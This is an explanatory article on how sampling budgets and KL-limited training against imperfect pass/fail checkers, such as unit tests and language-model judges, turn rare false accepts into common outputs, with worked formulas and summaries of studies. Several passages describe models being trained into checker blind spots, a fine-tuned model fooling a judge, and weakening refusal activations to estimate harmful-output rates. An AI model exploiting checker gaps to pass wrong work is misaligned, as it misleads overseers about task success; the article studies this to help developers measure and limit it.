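# How sample count and KL budget turn a checker's rare errors into common model behavior

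## What is a blind spot in a pass/fail checker, and how is optimization measured?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a prompt and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Developers who want more correct outputs have too many to read, so they usually sort them with an automatic checker. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which call the function the model wrote on fixed inputs and compare the results with stored answers. For mathematics, it may be a script that compares the final answer with an answer key. When no rule can check the output, a second language model grades it as pass or fail.

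Developers use these verdicts in two ways. They can draw many outputs and keep one that passes, or they can train the model so that passing outputs become more likely. Both are forms of optimization, and both favor outputs that pass, even when those outputs are wrong. A wrong output that passes once in a thousand draws hardly matters to a developer who draws once, but it can matter a great deal to one who draws ten thousand times or trains on every draw that passed. Calculating how much optimization it takes to make such an output common is largely arithmetic, but it requires a few definitions.

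### A coding task and its unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined programs that models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted decimal numbers to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. A longer test suite that included decimals exposed the bug. A passing solution to another problem broke on an empty list, and a passing solution to a third used a loop so slow that it timed out on larger inputs.

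The *policy* is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for a prompt, and the *base policy* is that distribution before any optimization. A *checker* is any procedure that returns only pass or fail. A wrong output that passes, like the integer-converting program, is a *false accept*, and a correct output that fails is a *false reject*. A *blind spot* is a set of wrong outputs that the checker systematically passes. In the HumanEval case, it includes every program that handles whole numbers correctly but decimals incorrectly.

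A blind spot is a systematic error, but much of the theory assumes random ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the checker as a noisy channel that flips the true verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the output. They acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, as when a stock phrase makes a language-model judge more likely to approve. Random flips favor no particular wrong output, so training tends to average them out, whereas a blind spot rewards the same wrong program every time it appears. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how consistently the checker passed wrong answers containing the trigger "python". Training collapsed when the checker always passed them, but was close to ideal, with a slight delay, when it passed them only half the time.

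The checker's verdict is a *proxy reward*, the score that optimization raises. It stands in for the *gold reward*, a trusted score. Researchers need a gold reward to detect false accepts, and in practice it is often just a better checker. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with about three tests each, and scored the results with MBPP+, which has about 105 per task. MBPP+ has errors too. For one task, its stored answers came from a buggy reference solution, so a correct program fails 48 of the 102 tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 outputs from one model's training that passed MBPP but failed MBPP+, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs. Most of the others failed because of defective tests, inputs that the task ruled out, disputable readings of the task, or time limits. Counting all 2,821 as false accepts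 would have roughly doubled the confirmed number.

### Three error rates

Most errors on this subject come from confusing the false-positive rate, the blind-spot mass and the false share. For one sample from the base policy, *c* is the probability that it is correct, *s* is the probability that it passes, and *b* is the probability that it is wrong and passes. The *false-positive rate*, *b*/(1 − *c*), is the share of wrong outputs that pass. The *blind-spot mass*, *b*, is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass. The *false share*, *b*/*s*, is the share of passing outputs that are wrong.

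Zhang's figures for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, are enough to work out all three over the course of training. About 58.8% of its outputs passed the MBPP tests and 50.0% passed both suites, which leaves 8.8% that passed the first and failed the second. If an output counts as correct only when it passes both, the same 8.8% gives three different rates:

| Rate | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
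| False-positive rate, b/(1 − c) | wrong outputs | 17.6% |
| Blind-spot mass, b | all outputs | 8.8% |
| False share, b/s | passing outputs | 15.0% |

The terms used in the literature often don't make clear which rate is meant. Zhang's "FP mass" is the false share. The paper describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded outputs in one passage and of all outputs in another, and only the second fits its other numbers. Zhang also found a pooled rate of 15.30% before training, measured over samples that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, repeats the 15.30%, but its wording could easily mean a share of all samples, or of the samples that the longer tests reject.

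Papers use "false-positive rate" for different quantities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) it means the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, which is the meaning used here. Two other papers use it for the fraction of passing programs that are judged wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 1.85% because reviewers rejected 4 of 216 patches that had passed the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, reports a manual check of one passing program for each of 50 problems that a model had "solved", in some cases after a million samples per problem. Under the original tests, 62% of those programs were wrong. The rate was 4% after the team generated more tests and dropped problems with too few tests. The paper also notes that drawing fewer samples or choosing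 easier problems tends to lower the rate, even though neither changes the tests.

A false share therefore depends on both the checker and the policy. Less obviously, so does the false-positive rate, since it depends on which wrong outputs the policy produces. If training moves a model's wrong answers into a blind spot, the false-positive rate climbs toward 100% even if the tests stay the same. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, while a checker used in training faces outputs that keep changing. A low rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low during training.

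### Samples and nats

The simplest measure of optimization is the number of samples, *n*. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the base policy, runs the checker on each and returns one that passes. It optimizes only by selecting among outputs and doesn't change the model's weights. Because the checker returns only pass or fail, it cannot rank the outputs that pass, so a correct program that passes is no more likely to be chosen than a false accept, an incorrect program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues study the version that keeps drawing until an output passes. On any one prompt, the accuracy of the returned output is one minus the share of passing outputs that are false accepts, and more computation cannot raise it.

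Training changes the probabilities themselves, and *KL divergence* measures by how much. For each output, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its base probability, then average over outputs drawn from the new policy:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(y) · ln[ new(y) / base(y) ]

KL divergence is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose one output in a thousand lies in a blind spot, and optimization raises this to one in two without changing the relative probabilities among outputs inside it or among those outside it. Each output in the blind spot is now 500 times as likely as before, and ln 500 is 6.21. Every other output is about half as likely, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The new policy produces each kind half the time, so the divergence is 0.5 × 6.21 − 0.5 × 0.69, or 2.76 nats. If optimization instead moved every output into the blind spot, the divergence would be ln 1000,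 or 6.91 nats.

A five-hundredfold increase takes under three nats because nats are logarithmic units. These figures are for whole outputs. Spread over a program of 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), 2.76 nats is less than 0.006 per token, so a per-token plot can look nearly flat even when the model has changed a lot.

A *KL budget* is an upper limit on this divergence. Training more often penalizes the divergence instead of capping it. Cai and colleagues write the standard objective as the expected reward minus a coefficient, beta, times the KL divergence from a reference policy. A larger beta keeps the model closer to where it started. Some runs, including Zhang's, set beta to zero, which removes the penalty.

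*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on a checker's verdicts. In its common form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the checker gives each a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. Each output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so a false accept gets the same credit as a correct answer in the same group. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The next group comes from the updated policy, so small shifts can compound. If four outputs in a group of eight pass, each of the four has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

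Developers sometimes use the same checker first as the training reward and later to select among finished outputs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) treats the two uses separately because training averages verdicts over a group of outputs before making a small update to the model, whereas selection acts immediately on the top-scoring output. The same error rate may therefore do different amounts of damage in the two uses.

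### Three prompts, one blind spot

The calculations below use one invented example. The checker passes every correct output, and b is 0.001 on every prompt. The prompts differ only in how often the base policy is right: 20% of the time on an easy prompt, 0.1% on a hard one, and never on an impossible one, where the task is beyond the model's ability.

| Prompt | Correct (c) | Wrong and passing (b) | Pass rate (s) | False-positive rate | False share |
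|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

The checker's false-positive rate is low and almost the same on all three prompts, but a passing output is nearly always right on the easy prompt, right about half the time on the hard one, and always wrong on the impossible one. This is because the blind spot stays the same size while the number of correct outputs that pass changes. Someone who audited the checker by its false-positive rate would therefore rate it excellent on all three prompts.

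The example assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that b is the same on every prompt. Real checkers do reject correct work. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), 35 of 122 programming-contest problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the problem's own tests. False rejects lower s but don't change b, so they raise the false share. If the checker failed half the correct outputs on the hard prompt, the false share there would rise from 50% to 67%. The value of b also varies across real prompts. On the 77 training tasks that Zhang had already flagged as leaky, 45.9% of passing outputs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

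Optimization *finds* a blind spot when an output from it turns up among the samples and passes. The chance of this depends mainly on b and the number of samples drawn, and it is much the same for all three prompts. The blind spot *dominates* when most of what the process returns or reinforces is wrong. On the impossible prompt, this happens with the first pass. On the easy prompt, about 199 of every 200 passes from the base policy are still correct after the blind spot has been found, so something else has to change before it dominates.

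Some experiments start with models whose outputs rarely fall in the checker's blind spot, and others with models whose outputs often do. The base model in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) showed any of 14 known patterns for fooling a language-model judge in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. The researchers fine-tuned it to produce the patterns before they trained it against the judge. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of passing outputs were already wrong at the start, and GRPO raised that share to 97.8%. In Zhang's models, around 15% of passing outputs were in the blind spot at the start, and the share was still around 15% after 400 steps of GRPO.

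## How many samples does it take for a wrong answer to get through?

One draw from the base policy avoids being a false accept with probability 1 − b. If the draws are independent, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − b)^n, so the chance that at least one false accept turns up is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − b)^n ≤ n · b

The bound on the right holds because the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. It is accurate while n · b is small and useless once n · b reaches 1. With b = 0.001, the chance of at least one false accept is 9.5% in a hundred draws, where the bound is 10%, and 63% in a thousand draws, where the bound is 100%.

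At that value of b, the chance reaches 50% at n = 693 and 95% at n = 2,995. For any small b, the two thresholds are close to 0.69/b and 3/b, because (1 − b)^n is close to e^(−nb). Both are roughly inversely proportional to b, so a developer who cuts b tenfold by writing better tests loses the whole gain by drawing ten times as many samples.

### From found to returned

A false accept among the samples does harm only if the developer ends up using it. Suppose the developer returns the first output that passes, which gives the same odds as picking at random among all the passing ones. Draw number k puts a false accept in the developer's hands if the first k − 1 draws all fail and draw k is wrong and passes. That has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · b, and adding it up over all n draws gives

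P(false accept returned) = (b/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The bracket is the chance that anything passes at all, and b/s is the false share. For the three invented prompts, all with b = 0.001, the formulas give:

| Draws (n) | Found, any prompt | Returned, easy | Returned, hard | Returned, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
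| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 43% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.5% | 50% | almost 100% |

On the easy prompt, the risk levels off at the false share of 0.5%. On the impossible prompt, the developer returns a false accept whenever one turns up. The hard prompt falls between the two. After a thousand draws, the developer ends up with a false accept 43% of the time, a correct answer 43% of the time, and nothing that passes 14% of the time.

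This kind of selection multiplies the false-accept rate by at most 1/s, which is about 5 on the easy prompt, 500 on the hard one and 1,000 on the impossible one.

### Why more samples stop helping

The probability that one sample is correct and passes is *a* = s − b. The chance of returning a correct answer is then (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^n], which rises with n toward a ceiling of a/s, the checker's *precision* on that prompt. The chance of returning a wrong answer has the same bracketed factor, so the odds of a correct answer to a wrong one are a to b for any n. Extra draws only reduce the chance that nothing passes, and they do so faster when s is large. Reaching half the ceiling takes about three draws on the easy prompt and about 346 on the hard one.

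Stroebl and colleagues concluded that no number of samples from a weak model can match a single attempt by a strong model if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weak model's accuracy among outputs that pass the checker. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models of different strengths, and found that several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with an infinite sampling budget.

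The ceiling also determines whether a developer should keep drawing when false accepts are harmful. Suppose a false accept does λ times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The expected net benefit of n draws is then (a − λb)/s times the bracketed term, and its sign does not depend on n. If we ignore the computation used, further draws on any single prompt are therefore either always worth making or never worth making. The easy prompt is worth attempting if λ is below 200, and the hard one only if λ is below 1.

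Across a whole benchmark, the best number of attempts can still be finite. At λ = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The number is this low because the prompts left unsolved after a few attempts are the ones where a passing answer is most likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the same result, that a passing answer is more likely to be wrong on a harder prompt.

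### A formula for several models and an unreliable checker

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, generalized this arithmetic and built a planning method on it called SPLIT, which uses a small labeled pilot to decide how to divide a budget among models, samples and checks. The checker passes a correct output with probability τ, and f is its false-positive rate. In the notation used here, a = τc and b = f(1 − c), and for one model the success formula is exactly (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^n]. When a developer draws n_m samples from each of several models m and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

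S = ∫₀¹ Σ_m n_m · a_m · (1 − s_m·u)^(n_m − 1) · Π_{l≠m} (1 − s_l·u)^(n_l) du

The proof derives the integral by giving every sample a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Picking at random among the passing samples is then the same as taking the one that arrives first. A correct sample that arrives at time u is picked if it passes and no other passing sample arrived earlier. Each other sample from model l passes and arrives before u with probability s_l·u, so it contributes a factor of (1 − s_l·u). Averaging over u gives the integral.

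Adding a second model does not remove the ceiling on precision for a given prompt. As the budget grows with the mix held fixed, precision tends to Σ n_m·a_m divided by Σ n_m·s_m, which lies between the individual models' precisions. A second model can still help by solving prompts that the first one fails, though Iyengar found that models mostly fail on the same prompts.

The formula is exact if the samples for a given task are independent of each other. The tasks themselves can differ, since the formula applies to each one separately and the results are then averaged. Iyengar warns that duplicate or nearly duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially at large n. This worry seems overstated for independent draws from one fixed model, because b already counts a repeated wrong program each time it appears. Independence fails when an agent bases its second attempt on its first, and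 the formula also no longer applies if the developer removes duplicates before choosing an answer.

Iyengar also proves that the real checker's success rate is at most n times the average of b below that of a checker that passes the same correct outputs and no wrong ones. By this n · b bound, which also appeared above, false accepts have little effect when n is far below 1/b, but they can lower the success rate substantially as n approaches 1/b.

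### What the evidence supports

Iyengar reused the samples from *Large Language Monkeys*, 10,000 for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of n samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reaches 98%, while majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, stays near 43%. With enough samples, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and on many of these problems the model rarely gives the correct one.

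This 55-point gap shows that generating a correct answer and picking it out are separate problems. It is weaker evidence about pass/fail checkers, because a majority vote compares samples with each other rather than passing or failing each one, so it has no false-positive rate. For the pass/fail curves on MATH, Iyengar simulated a checker by starting from the real correctness labels and drawing random verdicts at chosen error rates. The formula matches those curves closely, which confirms the algebra, but a checker simulated this way was almost certain to produce curves that match.

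Real tests are a better trial than the simulated checker. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, on the few public tests that come with each problem, and used the full test suites as the gold reward. Forecasts extrapolated from small pilots to 8,192 samples were off by 2.13 percentage points on average, compared with 2.77 for a power law fitted to the same pilots. With the simulated checker, the errors were 1.9 and 7.6. The advantage on real tests is statistically significant but small, probably because those tests pass few wrong programs, so the ceiling matters less. Iyengar acknowledges this and bases the argument on choosing good allocations, where SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight.

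Because of this ceiling, a developer can stop sampling a prompt once one output has passed, since more draws cannot improve the odds of success. In simulated replays on CodeContests, stopping at the first pass kept the success rate about the same and saved 5–25% of the budget. Moving the saved budget to problems that still had no passing output raised overall success by an average of 0.56 points.

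### Does it help to ask the checker again?

Checking each answer more than once might raise precision even if drawing more samples cannot. A second run doesn't help if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, as unit tests normally do. But a language-model judge can change its verdict between calls, so a developer can call it several times, or call several judges, and take the majority verdict.

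Taking a majority vote over several checker calls works well when the calls' errors are independent. Suppose every correct output has a 90% chance of passing each call and every wrong one has a 20% chance. A majority vote of three calls then passes 97.2% of the correct outputs and 10.4% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 40% of the time, the precision ceiling rises from 75% to 86%.

Real errors are correlated because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Iyengar models this by giving each output its own probability *q* of passing a single call. As the number of calls grows, a majority vote comes to pass every output with *q* above one half and fail every output with *q* below it. A wrong answer convincing enough to pass most single calls will then pass every time.

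Whether this hurts depends on what happens to correct answers. Let T_k be the share of correct outputs that pass a majority of k calls, and F_k the share of wrong ones. The precision ceiling is

c·T_k / [c·T_k + (1 − c)·F_k]

On a given prompt the only part of this that changes with k is the ratio F_k/T_k. Going from one call to k calls therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

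Repeated checking hurts when it raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than it raises the pass rate of right ones.

In Iyengar's example, a model is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% pass the checker on 75% of calls and the rest pass on 5%, so a single call passes 47% of wrong answers. Of its correct answers, 90% always pass and 10% never do. With unlimited calls, a majority vote passes 60% of wrong answers and still 90% of correct ones, so the ceiling (the share of passing answers that are correct) falls from 56.1% to 50%. If instead each correct answer passes on 60% of calls, the majority vote passes all of them. Their pass rate then rises by 67% in relative terms, compared with 28% for wrong answers, and the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

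The majority rule causes much of the damage in the first case. If the developer requires all nine calls to pass, a wrong answer with q = 0.75 gets through only 7.5% of the time, and the ceiling rises to about 93%. In the second case, the same rule would lower the ceiling to about 13%, because a correct answer passes all nine calls just 1% of the time. No voting rule removes a wrong answer that passes every call.

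To see which case is closer to reality, Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language-model judges and treated each call as a call to one of them at random:

| Going from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Pass rate of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks where the ceiling moved | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Change in measured success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

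On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. The harm was tiny, though, and the average ceiling hardly moved, so the realistic downside of extra checking there is wasted computation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain from extra calls grew with the number of samples, from 1.2 points with 4 samples to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

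### Rates too small to see in a test

All of these formulas need b, and a dangerous b can be too small to measure directly. If an audit of m samples finds no false accepts, b could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence. A developer who plans n draws and wants at most a 5% chance of a false accept among them needs b below 0.05/n, and establishing that takes about 60n test samples with no false accepts. For 1,000 draws, the developer would need 60,000 samples and would have to compare every one that passes the checker against a gold reward. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) proves a similar lower bound for selection by top score, where certifying the accuracy of best-of-n to within ε takes at least on the order of n/ε generated answers.

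Two lines of work try to do better than this. They target harmful outputs rather than false accepts, but they also have to estimate the probability of a rare kind of output.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test on a few prompts to forecast what happens over many. Each prompt i has its own probability p_i of producing the unwanted behavior. With one output per prompt, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), which is 1 − (1 − b)^n with a different b for each prompt. Much of the risk comes from the prompts with the highest p_i, which a small test will probably miss.

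The method extrapolates from the worst prompts in the test. It converts each p_i into a score, −ln(−ln p_i), which rises with p_i and has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, each plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a fraction of 1/n gives the likely highest score among n prompts, and converting that score back gives a probability. The method uses a straight line because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take this form.

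Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. To avoid sampling huge numbers of outputs, they mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

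The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the log-normal curve. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the misses were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, which fits its reliance on just ten data points. In a smaller trial that measured the probabilities by repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assumed throughout that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

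Measuring p_i for a single prompt is the costly step, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it cheaper with *importance sampling*. They draw outputs from an altered model that produces the rare behavior often, then correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(y_i) · target(y_i) / altered(y_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the same output. On average, this estimate equals the true probability. If the original model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 draws, 500 draws would contain 0.05 harmful outputs on average, whereas 500 draws from an altered model that is harmful half the time would contain 250. The researchers made the altered model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated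 with refusing a request, and they tuned how much to weaken it.

On 313 harmful requests and five models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is least reliable at the lowest rates, where the method is most needed. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful output on average, so the reference estimate is very noisy.

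Checking a single output per request can miss harmful responses that appear in repeated ordinary sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B always wrote its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one. Some of that increase may come from errors by the language model that judged the responses, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response on 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved.

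They also used their estimates to predict the worst case on new prompts, and the predictions agreed well with the results. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 prompts (25 rewordings of each of 309 requests) to the test and the rest to a simulated deployment. Rewordings of the same request therefore very likely ended up on both sides, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests. Even so, one change of phrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

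A developer could apply either method to a checker by replacing "harmful" with "wrong and passes", but only if someone already knows what the blind spot looks like. The fixed-text shortcut requires an example of a false accept. Importance sampling requires the model's weights, a way to push the model toward the blind spot, and a gold reward that detects the result. For a blind spot that nobody has noticed, the developer has only the 3/m limit from clean audited samples.

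## Why do wrong accepts pile up on hard prompts?

A checker that passes 5% of wrong outputs can be reliable on one prompt and nearly useless on the next. If the checker never rejects correct work, Bayes' rule gives the false share in terms of the correct rate *c* and the false-positive rate *f*:

false share = f(1 − c) / [c + f(1 − c)]

Put as odds, there are f · (1 − c)/c wrong outputs for every correct one among those that pass. Better tests reduce f, but (1 − c)/c depends only on the model and the prompt. With f fixed at 5%, the false share runs from almost nothing to almost everything:

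| Correct (c) | Pass rate (s) | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

When c is roughly equal to f, about half of the passing outputs are wrong. As c falls further, correct outputs become rarer while wrong ones still pass at about the same rate.

### What a long wait reveals

Developers rarely know c, but they can see how many draws a prompt took before one passed. Long runs of failures happen mostly on prompts with low pass rates, and on those prompts the false share tends to be high. The number of draws is useful only as evidence about the prompt, because on any single prompt a pass on the tenth draw is as likely to be correct as a pass on the first.

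Stroebl and colleagues worked this out for a model with two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The checker passes every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The false share is therefore 3.6% on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones, and the mix shifts quickly with each failure:

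| First pass on draw | Chance that the task is hard | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 16% |
| 2 | 65% | 42% |
| 3 | 93% | 58% |
| 4 | 99% | 62% |

The developer can use the same numbers to decide when to stop drawing samples. If false accepts are again λ times as harmful as correct answers are useful, another draw is worthwhile only if the false share at that draw is below 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the limit is 50%, so the developer should stop after two draws, or after one with λ = 2. With λ above about 5, even the first draw does more harm than good.

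### Experts re-mark answers that passed

*Mining or Synthesis?* (February 2026) applies this reasoning to training data. In the method it examines, a model writes N solutions to each problem, a checker marks each one as passing or failing, and the model trains on pairs of one passing and one failing solution. A problem enters the data only if at least one solution passes, so a larger N adds problems that a smaller N would have left out.

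The paper's amplification formula is the Bayes formula above, which doesn't contain N. The dependence on N comes from an assumption about "marginal" samples, meaning those that first pass when the budget reaches N. The researchers assume that such a problem has a pass rate of exactly 1/N, that f is the same on every problem, and that the checker never rejects correct work. Solving for c and substituting it into the formula gives

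false share of a marginal sample = f(N − 1)/(1 − f), up to a maximum of 100%

With f at 5%, the formula gives 5% at N = 2, 37% at N = 8 and 100% at N = 20. The last figure is too high because the formula treats one pass in 20 attempts as a pass rate of 5%. A problem that first passes on its twentieth attempt may have a pass rate of 10% and have passed late by chance.

An appendix to the paper deals with this by treating c as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and proves that the expected false share still rises with N. That share is Nf/(1 + Nf), or 29% at N = 8 and 50% at N = 20.

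To test the prediction, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem, and a script compared the final answers with a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematics PhDs then re-marked 100 passing solutions from each group. Each solution had one marker, who didn't know its group. Two language models also re-marked 1,000 passing solutions per group.

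| Share of passing solutions marked wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, each human figure is uncertain by nine or ten points either way. The rise from 28% to 49% is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be. The language models found about half as many errors as the humans, or fewer, in every group, so a developer who used them as the gold reward would badly underestimate the problem.

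The version of the formula that averages over c also fits the experts' findings much better than the 1/N version does. If f is set so that each version matches the 28% in the first group, the 1/N version predicts 56–84% for the second group and 100% for the third, while the version that averages over c predicts 37–44% and 49–61%.

A "wrong" solution here can have a correct final answer. An answer matcher passes only solutions whose final answer agrees with the key, so most of the rejected solutions probably had the right answer and a bad argument. The language models had explicit instructions to fail such solutions. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2 drifted into strings of unrelated words and then stated 2.414, which is correct to three decimals. A developer who trains a model on the whole text should count passing this solution as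 a false accept, though one who needs only the number would not.

### The same tests, weaker and stronger models

Unit tests give a cleaner case because the output is a program that either works or doesn't. Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the gold reward. They drew extra samples (1,000 per HumanEval task) from Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed.

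They also removed tasks with unreliable tests, which left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. They dropped 28 of the MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug in how the extended suite compared large numbers. But the same rule would also remove any task where the original tests passed only wrong programs.

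The share of passing programs that were wrong fell almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose, and this held across several model families. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the link with accuracy was stronger on those tasks alone. A difficult task with thorough tests produces few passes, but nearly all of them are correct. Wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs did.

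To find the best number of attempts, K, Stroebl and colleagues put the 200 samples for each HumanEval task in random order 1,000 times. They scored the first sample to pass within K attempts as 1 if it was correct and −λ if it was wrong, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When λ was 0, more attempts never lowered the score. At higher values of λ the best K was usually small, and in their two-type model with λ = 10 it was zero for almost every language model. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of accepted samples that were wrong rose much more slowly with K, so the best K was far higher when λ was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this. Those models' tasks may divide less sharply into easy and hard, in which case needing many attempts to get a pass is weaker evidence that a task is hard.

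The models date from 2024 or earlier, so which of the weaker ones could match GPT-4o, the strongest, by resampling is now of historical interest. The link between accuracy and false accepts has held up better. Iyengar reanalyzed the released samples in 2026 and reported a rank correlation between accuracy and false-positive rate of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. Three models on CodeContests were ordered the same way.

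Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the false share, which falls as models improve. Iyengar uses it for the fraction of wrong programs that pass, which rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both trends can occur together. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. The false share is 12% for the weak model and 5% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

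In Iyengar's figures, a weak model's wrong programs rarely pass the tests. Its passing programs are often wrong mainly because it writes so few correct ones. This undercuts one explanation that Stroebl and colleagues suggested for the original result, which is that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the tasks less well.

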